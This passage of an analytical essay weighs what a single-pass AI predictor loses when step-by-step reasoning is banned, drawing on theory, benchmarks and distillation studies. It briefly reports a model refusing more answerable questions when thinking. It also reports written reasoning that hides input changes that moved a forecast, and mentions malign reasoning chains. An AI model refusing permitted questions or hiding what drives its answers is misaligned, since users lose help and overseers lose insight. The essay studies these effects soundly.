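
The cup task is unusual because, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, shallow circuits fail even on typical lists. With all 120 rearrangements, a circuit can rule out half of the possible results by counting the swaps, but it still fails on at least a fixed share of long lists. With only the 60 that He, Fan and colleagues used, it can't do better than chance. This is because a difficult list can be disguised as a random one. The disguise works by inserting a random one of the 60 rearrangements, followed by its reverse, between each pair of neighbouring instructions, then merging each instruction with the pieces beside it. The new list looks completely random,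 but the old list's result can be worked out from the new one's. A shallow circuit that did better than guessing on random lists would therefore lead to a shallow method for all lists. There is no obvious way to disguise a question about protein folding like this.

The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit. For any fixed length, a large enough circuit could store all the answers. He, Fan and colleagues found that their networks could follow about 8 instructions in a single pass with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Each doubling of the layers multiplied the number of instructions by almost four. At that rate, a 64-layer network trained for the task would manage more than 5,000. This extrapolates from only three points, but it suggests that depth alone wouldn't stop a large model from following a list of ordinary length.

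Large models do much worse than that in practice. The same researchers described the cup task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, it got 62% of four-step lists right. With the chain erased, it and its smaller relatives never scored above 3%. But they did just as badly on a version where order didn't matter and counting was enough, so the depth theorems can't explain the failure. Presumably the models had never learned to do this kind of task in a single pass, and the theory doesn't guarantee that training will find a shallow method when one exists.

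Many useful questions may need little serial work. He, Fan and colleagues discuss Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 and that returns a probability for every possible answer in one pass. They expect a single pass to be enough for its intended uses, which are classification, routing, information extraction and guardrails. Only measurement can show how much a ban would reduce performance on a typical research question.

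### A thousand conjectures

A predictor that can't follow a long list of shuffles in a single pass can still be well calibrated. It can give the statement "cup A ends up first" a probability of 0.2, and over many lists the statement will be true one time in five. But these answers don't help anyone find cup A.

The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, can measure this loss. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. If half of 1,000 conjectures are true, a single pass that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.5² = 0.25. If a system that can reason at length settles 800 of them correctly, answering 1 or 0, and answers 0.5 for the other 200, it scores 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

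Both systems are perfectly calibrated. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate calibration from the rest of the score. Group the statements by the probability the predictor gave them. Let p_k be the probability for group k, w_k the group's share of all statements, o_k the fraction of the group that is true, and o the fraction true overall. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (o_k - o)^2 \;+\; o(1 - o).$$

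The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which is large when the predictor's answers separate true statements from false ones. The last term depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.25.

| Answers to the 1,000 conjectures | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 800 settled, all correctly; 0.5 for the rest | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
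| 800 settled, a quarter of them wrongly; 0.5 for the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The last row assumes that the mistakes fall equally on true and false conjectures. This system's answers are more informative than the single pass's, but it loses the whole gain because it answers with certainty and is right only three times in four. If it answered 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, it would score 0.20. Long reasoning therefore improves a probability only if the system doesn't become much more confident than its accuracy justifies, and a loop that treats its own guesses as evidence is likely to become that overconfident.

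A real single pass will usually have some resolution. For whole numbers around 8,633, a predictor that always answers 0.11, the share of primes, scores about 0.098. One that also rules out multiples of 2, 3 and 5 answers 0 for those and 0.41 for the rest, and scores about 0.065. Trial division brings the score to 0. Surface features provide about a third of the possible improvement here, and the rest takes longer work. These proportions will differ for every kind of question.

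Low resolution is easy to miss when the event is rare. If a guardrail blocks any action with at least a 1% chance of serious harm, and one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, a predictor that can't tell the actions apart will answer 0.001 for all of them. The predictor is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score of about 0.001 looks very good, but the guardrail never blocks anything. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little computation, so a ban on step-by-step reasoning that causes more of these mistakes would add to the harms outside the argument.

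They also expect longer reasoning to improve resolution. Their example is a proof sketch, which may justify more confidence in a conjecture than a network's direct answer could.

### Sensible probabilities for unproved statements

A probability of 0.41 can be a good answer about 8,633, even though arithmetic alone makes the statement false. Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1 and every refutable one a probability of 0, however long the proof. It assumes a reasoner who sees all logical consequences at once. A reasoner without time to work them all out has what philosophers call logical uncertainty.

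*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. In its model, a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share, which is its probability for that statement, while a slow and reliable process keeps publishing new theorems. The prices meet the standard if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that an algorithm can do this.

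As a result, the prices become consistent with one another in the long run. They also come to reflect patterns among provable statements before the proofs arrive, because otherwise a trader who noticed such a pattern first could profit from it. Where no efficient method finds a pattern, the prices converge to the frequencies. For example, suppose a digit of π is so far out that nobody has time to compute it. If the digits look random to every efficient method, the sensible price for the statement that this digit is a 7 is about 0.1.

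By this standard, it isn't irrational for a single pass to give 0.2 for a cup or 0.41 for a number, since a reasoner who has had very little time would answer in a similar way. The comparison is loose, because the guarantees of logical induction hold only in the long run and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

Logical induction also helps to show when thinking should change a probability. The market's prices move in response to theorems, without any new observation of the world. "89 × 97 = 8,633" is true whoever writes it, and anyone can check it, so a predictor that reads this line in its own chain of thought should lower its probability that 8,633 is prime to 0. A randomly drawn line such as "this number looks prime" should not change that probability. A chain of thought can contain both kinds of line, and a strict ban removes both. The price in Garrabrant's market would fall to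 0 as soon as somebody did the division, but a predictor under such a ban, with its weights fixed, will give 0.41 however often anyone asks.

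## How much do today's models lose when they must answer at once?

Researchers can measure the loss by giving a model the same questions with and without letting it write out steps. The loss is large in mathematics, noticeable in graduate-level science and factual recall, and small in most tests of forecasting. But many of the measured losses in mathematics and science are too low, because a model with its reasoning switched off usually still reasons step by step in its answer.

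### Prompted chains of thought in 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chains of thought (CoT) with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

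They then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and saw the same pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 67 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and up to 42 on the harder competition problems of MATH. Questions about common sense or reading comprehension showed almost no gain. On MMLU, a broad exam covering school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's output.

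To find out why step-by-step reasoning helped, Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan for each problem, usually as a short program. They then compared three ways of using the plan: the model answered straight from it, the model worked through it in text, or ordinary software ran it. Having a plan didn't account for most of the improvement. Working through it in text helped a lot, and running it in software usually helped more. The models were weakest at doing calculations and keeping track of the results, roughly as the theory of shallow circuits would predict.

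These models wrote steps because a prompt told them to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and the gains have grown. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues compared conventional models with reasoning models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4o, a conventional model, got 7.3% on the 2025 AIME and 48.1% on GPQA, while the reasoning model o3-mini got 78.0% and 77.7%. Because these are different models, the written steps can't explain the whole gap. Still, reasoning now seems to help more with science questions than the 2024 survey suggested, although the reasoning models did worse in biology and chemistry than in physics despite writing more.

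### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some recent models can be switched between reasoning in a marked block of text before they answer and leaving that block empty. The two modes can be compared without changing the network's weights.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching off reasoning in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, lowered its score by 10 points on MATH-500 (a selection of competition problems), 11 on GPQA and 39 on the 2024 AIME. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reports losses of 13 to 15 points on three mathematics tests for a model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. That model's score on the hardest GPQA questions also fell from 24.8% to 18.2%, but random guessing would score 25%, so this drop is weak evidence about its ability in science.

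Thinking can help a model recall a fact, even though there is nothing to calculate. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and told them to reply with the answer alone. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the study showed it the original passage up to where the fact appeared, then had it continue the passage or answer a question about the fact. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. When asked in other ways, they failed to recall 26–34% of them with thinking off and 11–12% with thinking on. Thinking helped most with facts from little-read pages and with reversed questions. For example, a model might know where Oasis played their first show but fail to say which band played its first show at that club.

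A Predictor would have an easier task, because the user supplies the candidate answer. When Calderon and colleagues let the models choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder than the others. So in some of the recall failures, the model failed to produce a name that it would have recognised.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a much smaller gain from thinking, 2.3 points on average over 30 pairs of models. The results ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably did worse because it refused more questions when thinking. Thinking also added nothing on the questions about facts so obscure that the models had presumably never stored them. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes models that answer correctly at once but wrongly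 after thinking. Longer reasoning adds no new evidence about a fact the model has only partly learned, and it can lead the model to confuse one person or place with another.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares forecasts a model had to give immediately with forecasts it made after a chain of thought. The immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of the questions, and reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that asking for a chain of thought improved the Brier score by 0.011, which could be due to chance. *Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* suggests that low to moderate reasoning effort is often the best compromise for predicting series of numbers over time.

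Quick answers look worse in a test of GPT-5.4. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested the model on 90 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. When the model could reason and search the web freely, its forecasts were much worse at low reasoning effort. A scaffold that broke each question into parts kept forecast quality fairly steady. But reasoning effort can also change how much a model searches, so missing evidence may explain some of the drop.

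*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had three open models predict how individual people had answered a survey. Thinking changed accuracy by at most 2 points and took 3 to 21 times as long. But it raised the correlation between predicted and actual answers, from 0.50 to 0.59 in the best case, so accuracy alone may miss some improvement.

| Test | Models | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Text written with reasoning off | Study |
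|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 83% | 93% | 958 tokens | Wang and colleagues |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 24% | 63% | 4,062 tokens | Wang and colleagues |
| AIME 2025 | A model distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 20% | 33% | 6,614 tokens | *The Zero-Step Thinking* |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B | 48% | 59% | 1,365 tokens | Wang and colleagues |
| Wikipedia facts | Strongest of 13 models | 26–34% not recalled | 11–12% not recalled | The answer only | Calderon and colleagues |
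| Facts from common to very obscure | 30 pairs | Baseline | 2.3 points higher on average | Not stated | *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* |
| Forecasting questions | One forecasting model | Baseline | Slightly more accurate | The answer only | *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* |

The mathematics and science rows come from small open models that are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. A stronger model may do more in a single pass, but it may also gain more from a long chain of reasoning, so the gaps could be wider or narrower for the leading systems.

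### Working hidden in the answer

With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on each AIME problem. It left the block marked for reasoning empty and reasoned in its answer instead, even writing "Wait — this is not correct". Wang and colleagues used another model to check such answers from three sizes of Qwen3, and it found reasoning in 92–100% of them. This is not very surprising, because the sample prompt in their paper asks for step-by-step reasoning.

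So writing about 4,000 tokens instead of 11,000 lowered the model's AIME score by 39 points. A predictor limited to a single pass would write no tokens before answering.

Wang and colleagues also trained separate models from one base, which gives a better idea of the cost. One learned only from long chains of reasoning and the other only from ordinary worked solutions. They scored 86.7% and 53.1% on MATH-500, and 33.3% and 2.3% on the 2024 AIME. The model without long chains still wrote around 430 to 580 tokens per problem, so a true single pass would presumably do worse. (The two sets of training examples came from different sources, and their quality may account for part of the gap.)

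In 2024, Sprague and colleagues came closer to testing a single pass, because their prompts demanded an immediate answer and they checked that it came early in the reply. Writing out steps raised their models' scores on GSM8K by up to 67 points. The model distilled from DeepSeek R1 lost only 13 points on the same test when its reasoning was off, but it still wrote 261 tokens per problem. The models are too different for a strict comparison, but a couple of hundred tokens may well be enough for most grade-school arithmetic.

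Another bias inflates the measured loss. Developers trained these models to use written steps, so removing the steps only at test time puts the models at a disadvantage. A network trained from the start to answer in one pass might do better.

### Combining two facts in one pass

The effect of forcing an immediate answer is easiest to see in questions that need just two steps, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" A model can answer by recalling that John Lennon performed the song and then that he married Yoko Ono. But it may also get the answer by association, having often read "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together. To avoid this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

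Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, instead invented 693 married couples and a birthplace for one partner in each. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They then trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on these facts. For 450 couples, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and in steps. For the other 243, the models were trained only on the separate facts and then tested on the combined question.

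The models mostly answered well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they had learned each separate fact perfectly.

In a single pass, the model has to find the spouse in an early layer so that a later layer can look up the birthplace. If training had spread the facts evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would have been in a usable order, and the models should have got about half of the questions right. Balesni and colleagues tried training the first kind of fact into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed. An extra training signal that rewarded it for representing the spouse internally didn't help either.

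The models could, however, combine two facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when only one fact was new. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

This matters for a predictor because its user can put relevant findings in the context, where a single pass may be able to combine them. It is harder to draw a conclusion from two findings that the network learned separately and the user hasn't thought to mention, and scientists would like help with such connections. The experiment used models from 2024 and a rather artificial kind of training, so the strongest current models may not fail as completely.

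### Effects on confidence

A predictor's probabilities matter more than its choice of answer, and written reasoning has a mixed record on them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that the model stated about the same confidence for a question whether it reasoned at length or answered immediately. Reasoning did make its choice of answer more consistent, and for about two-thirds of the questions it made the model more likely to choose the answer it already favored.

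A model's stated confidence can differ widely from the share of runs in which it gives the same answer. Suppose a model picks the same candidate in 60 of 100 immediate answers and in 85 of 100 reasoned ones, but writes "70% sure" every time. Using the share of runs as a probability would give a rise from 0.60 to 0.85, which would be overconfidence if accuracy hardly improved.

Sprague and colleagues found one study in which chains of thought clearly improved stated confidence, one of the few large gains outside mathematics and logic. But in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, a prompt for "Bayesian reasoning" made forecasts significantly worse, raising the Brier score by 0.03. Long chains also tended to entrench the starting belief in work by He and colleagues, which is another reason not to assume that more thought means better probabilities.

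These models output their confidence as text and were trained mostly for other purposes, so none of them is a Predictor. A network trained directly on probabilities might be better calibrated, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

### Do the written steps do the work?

Banning step-by-step reasoning might reduce a model's performance only slightly if the text of its reasoning chain hardly affected the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reviews several experiments that suggest the text has little effect. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30–60% of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and that cutting half of the steps barely lowered performance. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw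 no loss on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University got good results from meaningless strings of dots.

Kambhampati compares chains of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. The comparison fits the results on factual recall rather well, since the models had nothing to derive in those tasks. Calderon and colleagues cite related work that attributes the gain in recall partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts the model writes down along the way.

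Written reasoning can also leave out what drives an answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* altered the input in 1,792 cases by removing a news article or adding a distraction. In 119 of them, the forecast changed but the written reasoning gave no sign of it.

This is good evidence that a chain may be a poor record of how the model reached its answer, but much weaker evidence that the model could do without the chain. A model that has lost half of its steps still has the other half, which may repeat the important results, whereas a ban would remove every step. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tested answers at different points along the chain for five open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. Accuracy on GPQA and on a harder version of MMLU increased as more of the chain became available, although some answers went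 from right to wrong. In the cup task of He, Fan and colleagues, replacing the written results with filler reduced accuracy to chance. The content of a step seems to matter most when a later step depends on its result.

The dots don't depend on anything the model has produced, so a developer could add them to the end of the question and have the network process them all in a single pass. The strict ban would permit this, although the dots would add parallel computation but no depth.

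Some of the doubts may also apply only to older or smaller models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the accuracy collapse Apple found in reasoning models in 2025 came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Outsiders can't easily examine the newest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their raw chains of thought.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

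Developers can also add computation by running many chains in parallel. Balachandran and colleagues let each model try every problem five times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On logic puzzles of the satisfiability type, GPT-4o solved 35% this way, while o3-mini averaged 96% on single attempts. On GPQA, the same method raised GPT-4o's score to 74%, close to the best reasoning models, but five random guesses among four options would include the right one 76% of the time.

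AI work on frontier mathematics now uses a great many long chains of reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. A smooth force applied to a fluid initially at rest can make its speed grow without limit in a finite time. This was one of six Millennium Prize problems still unsolved, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

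The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached it 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. Another 17 hours went into writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Running so many agents probably cost millions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

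If the tokens were spread evenly, each of the 10,000 agents wrote about 13 million, or roughly 41 per second for 88 hours. A predictor under the strict ban would have one pass, whereas each agent had roughly 13 million in sequence, could use earlier results in each one, and exchanged findings with the other agents running in parallel.

However, OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed, because it includes no run in which the same model had the same tools and help but no written reasoning. Several other things may also have helped. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to pass the best ideas between groups. They also gave the agents a solution to a related problem, the Euler equations,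 which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. Partway through, they replaced the model with a version that had been trained further.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry. This result comes closer to showing what a chain of thought can do alone. Quanta describes the solution as the work of a general-purpose reasoning model in one attempt, and Bubeck indicated that the model reasoned without help from Lean. There is still no comparison with the same model answering at once, but such a comparison would hardly make sense for a long proof, since writing the proof already takes thousands of passes through the model.

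A user would have asked a Predictor only whether a smooth force can make the equations break down, and it could have given a sensible probability in a single pass, perhaps near one half. The 130 billion tokens went into producing the proof, which raises that probability almost to 1.

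## Can more training replace thinking time?

A network can do much of its computation once, during training, instead of repeating it for every question. Researchers call this amortization, after the accounting term for spreading one large cost over many uses. If the extra training uses T units of compute and saves s units on every answer, it breaks even after T/s answers.

The simplest kind of amortization is a lookup table. A developer could run trial division on every number below 10,000 and train a network to memorize the results. The network would then give 8,633 a probability near 0 of being prime in a single pass. This can't work for 30-digit numbers, because there are far too many to store. For those, training has to find a pattern that many questions share and that a fixed number of layers can compute.

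### Go and chess without looking ahead

Board games are a good place to measure how much thinking time training can replace, because researchers can make the same network play with and without search. In a search, ordinary code tries out moves and replies, and the network evaluates the positions they lead to.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. It searched 1,600 simulated continuations at each move, and training pushed its network to pick the move the search ranked highest without searching. After 40 days of training, Silver and colleagues measured an Elo rating of 3,055 when the network chose each move in a single pass, and 5,185 when it used search with five seconds per move. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means outscoring the opponent by ten to one.

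A rating of 3,055 is impressive for a single pass. The earlier AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 rated 3,144, and it used search. But the network still rated 2,130 points lower without search than with it, which implies that it would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Training didn't close the gap, partly because improving the network also improved the search, so the network was always learning from something stronger than itself.

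In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess, using about 15 billion judgements by Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine. Each judgement estimated the chance of winning after a given move in a given position. To play, the network rates every legal move separately and picks the best, so it works rather like a Predictor judging the statement "this move wins". It can't simply have memorised the answers, because chess has far too many positions.

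It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, however, it finished roughly 400 points behind Stockfish, its teacher, so it could expect to score about one point in eleven against it. (Ratings from different pools of players aren't comparable.)

Some of what looks like planning fits into a network's weights. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network called CF-240M that found the only drawing move in a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and a long king walk that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played. Whether such networks recognise patterns or run a small search inside their layers is a separate question.

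### The exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a rhombic board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaGo Zero's general method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and had 2,800 snapshots of them play one another. On the 9×9 board, a network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

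Since 15 is 10 to the power 1.18, the trade can be written as

$$\text{computation in play} \times (\text{computation in training})^{1.18} = \text{constant}$$

for a fixed playing strength. Suppose a program examines 64 positions before each move, and its developer wants the same strength from one position. Training has to grow by a factor of 64^(1/1.18), or about 34. Replacing a search of 512 positions takes about 200 times as much training.

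The longer training run saves computation overall only if the network is used often enough. Jones found that a network needing about 500,000 operations per pass was large enough for perfect play on this board. If the original training run took 10¹⁵ operations, a run 34 times as long takes an extra 3.3 × 10¹⁶. If the network stays the same size, each move then needs 63 fewer passes, which saves about 30 million operations, so the savings match the extra training after roughly a billion moves. A popular service may well answer a billion similar questions, but a researcher who wants to know whether one particular conjecture is true would do better to use the computation on that conjecture.

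Jones was surprised that the rate was so favourable to training, having expected search during play to need much less computation. The paper's reason for that expectation is that a search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for every position that might come up.

Applying the figure of fifteen to science would be rash. Hex has simple rules, and perfect play is achievable on a 9×9 board. The training needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each added row and column, so if the trend continued, an 11×11 board would need about 50 times as much as a 9×9 board. The benefit of training also varies by game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that playing strength rose much more slowly with training in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's data for Hex. Removing the same amount of search in those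 games would presumably take more training.

### A posterior in a single pass

A Predictor is supposed to match a posterior, and for small tables of data, training can already produce a single-pass network that comes close to one. The table might list a few hundred patients, with columns for age, blood pressure and whether a treatment worked. The question is how likely the treatment is to work for a new patient. Write D for the table, x for the new patient's measurements, y for the outcome and φ for a process that could have produced such data. The Bayesian answer averages over all such processes:

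$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi.$$

This integral is intractable for any realistic starting belief, as *Seldon TFM family* (2026) notes. Conventional methods approximate the posterior over φ again for every new table. *TabCUQ* (2026) contrasts these methods with prior-fitted networks, which learn in advance to predict directly from a table. Müller and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022, and *Seldon TFM family* presents a recent group of these networks.

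For example, suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and three tosses have given two heads and a tail. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.6 for heads on the next toss. Without knowing Bayes' rule or calculating an integral, a programmer could write code that repeatedly picks a random bias, simulates four tosses and trains a network to predict the fourth toss from the first three. Among the millions of cases with two heads in the first three tosses, the fourth is heads 60% of the time, so a network trained to minimise its prediction error will learn to answer 0.6.

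In *TabPFN*, Hollmann and colleagues (2022) applied this to tables. Their code draws a random process, generates a table from it and hides some of the outcomes for the network to predict. After this one-time training, a user can put a new table into the context and get a probability in a single pass. According to *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025), a later version has only about 7 million parameters and learned from about 130 million artificial tables. The random processes for that version are structural causal models, which are diagrams of causes and effects with an equation for each effect.

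In *Nature* in 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. On classification problems, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the best older methods that had been tuned for four hours, making it about 5,000 times as fast. In this case, more training replaced computation at prediction time and accuracy improved.

The task is unusually well suited to replacing thinking time with more training. The programmer can generate as many practice questions as the network needs, and knows the answer to each because the code that generates the table also generates the hidden outcome. All the relevant evidence is in the input. The network can compare many rows in parallel, so the task probably requires few long chains of steps that depend on one another.

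Much less of this applies to the Predictor's questions. Nobody can write a program that generates random worlds, each with its own biology, scientific literature and correct answer to whether a drug works. A program can easily generate random mathematical statements, but finding out which of the hard ones are true is the work the developer wanted to avoid.

Even with tables, the result depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real data. *Seldon TFM family* makes this point about accuracy, and *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes it about TabPFN's stated uncertainty, which follows from the starting belief its designers chose. A network can match its posterior very closely and still be wrong about a hospital whose patients don't behave like any of the random processes that generated the artificial data. Long tables also require a lot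 of computation, because the computation needed to compare every row with every other quadruples when the number of rows doubles.

### Training written steps into the weights

Models now solve some questions with a chain of thought, and a developer can try to train the network to reach the same answers without it. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng et al., 2024) points out that written steps show the network how to do the task during training and serve as a scratchpad when it answers. A network that must answer in one pass loses the scratchpad, but it could still learn from the steps.

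In an earlier attempt, Deng and colleagues' *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a teacher model wrote out its steps, which took about seventy tokens for a product of two five-digit numbers. A second model learned to predict the teacher's internal activations from the question alone, and a student model used those predictions to answer without writing out any steps.

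The 2024 method is simpler. To teach the network 12 × 34, the developer first trains it on the full working, 48 + 360, followed by the answer, 408. The developer then deletes the first bit of the working from the training examples and trains the network further, repeating this until the examples contain only the question and the answer. After each deletion, the network has to do a little more of the working internally.

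With this training, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers had failed beyond four digits. So some of the loss researchers measure when they switch off a model's reasoning could result from how the model learned. Multiplication is a favourable case, though, because constant-depth circuits can do it, so there was a shallow method to learn.

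Stepwise removal worked less well on word problems. Deng and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. It got 38% right after ordinary training without steps, 51% after stepwise removal and 68% when it could write its steps out. Stepwise removal therefore closed a bit less than half of the gap between the lowest and highest scores.

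Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta had more mixed results in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). They had Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, answer questions using various kinds of intermediate work. They kept the answers on which repeated runs agreed and trained the same model to give those answers immediately. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, accuracy rose from 30% to 98%. The model also learned to ignore misleading remarks in a prompt without first rewriting the prompt. But on GSM8K, its accuracy when answering immediately stayed at about 7%, although it could solve more than half of the problems with a chain of thought.

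These experiments mostly transferred a single procedure that applies in the same way to every question of its kind. A word problem also requires the model to work out which steps to take, and research questions are presumably more like word problems than like the last-letter task. Both experiments used old models. A larger network with more layers might learn to carry out longer chains of steps without writing them out, but neither Deng's group nor Yu's tested that on anything like current systems.

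### The loop moves to the laboratory

The single-pass players in Go, chess and Hex all learned from search, and Yu's Llama learned from its own intermediate text. A developer who bans step-by-step reasoning in the finished product may therefore still need a step-by-step reasoner to make the training data. Multiplication is an exception because ordinary code can write out the working. TabPFN is another because it has no teacher.

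Training a single-pass network on the final answers of many reasoning chains does make the loop safer in one way. In the supplement example, single chains ended at 0.55 or 0.22 when the right answer was 0.275. A network trained with squared error scores best by predicting the average of the chains' answers, which is correct in this example. A malign author who takes over very few chains would barely shift that average. Nobody acts on the individual chains, and the developer can throw out the bad ones before training.

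Averaging does not remove errors that the chains share. If they all drift towards the salesman and their average becomes 0.40, the student will learn 0.40, with no written steps to show where the number came from. This is a concern when developers have rewarded the teacher model for its results, because such rewards can shift the average. It matters less when something independent of the model checks the answers, such as a calculator or a proof checker.

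A teacher also has to be able to answer the question. Nobody could have trained a network on the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem before September 2026, because no reasoner had found it. A future network may well recall the result in a single pass, but only because the 10,000 agents have already worked out the proof.

### Lower loss in 2026

Developers mostly improve a language model's single pass in general, through pretraining, rather than training written steps into it one task at a time. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. The usual measure is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. This is close to a direct measure of single-pass prediction, because the network makes each prediction in one pass and reads only real text, never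 its own output.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models on company code held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics had about 0.76. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, compared with about one year at the later rate.

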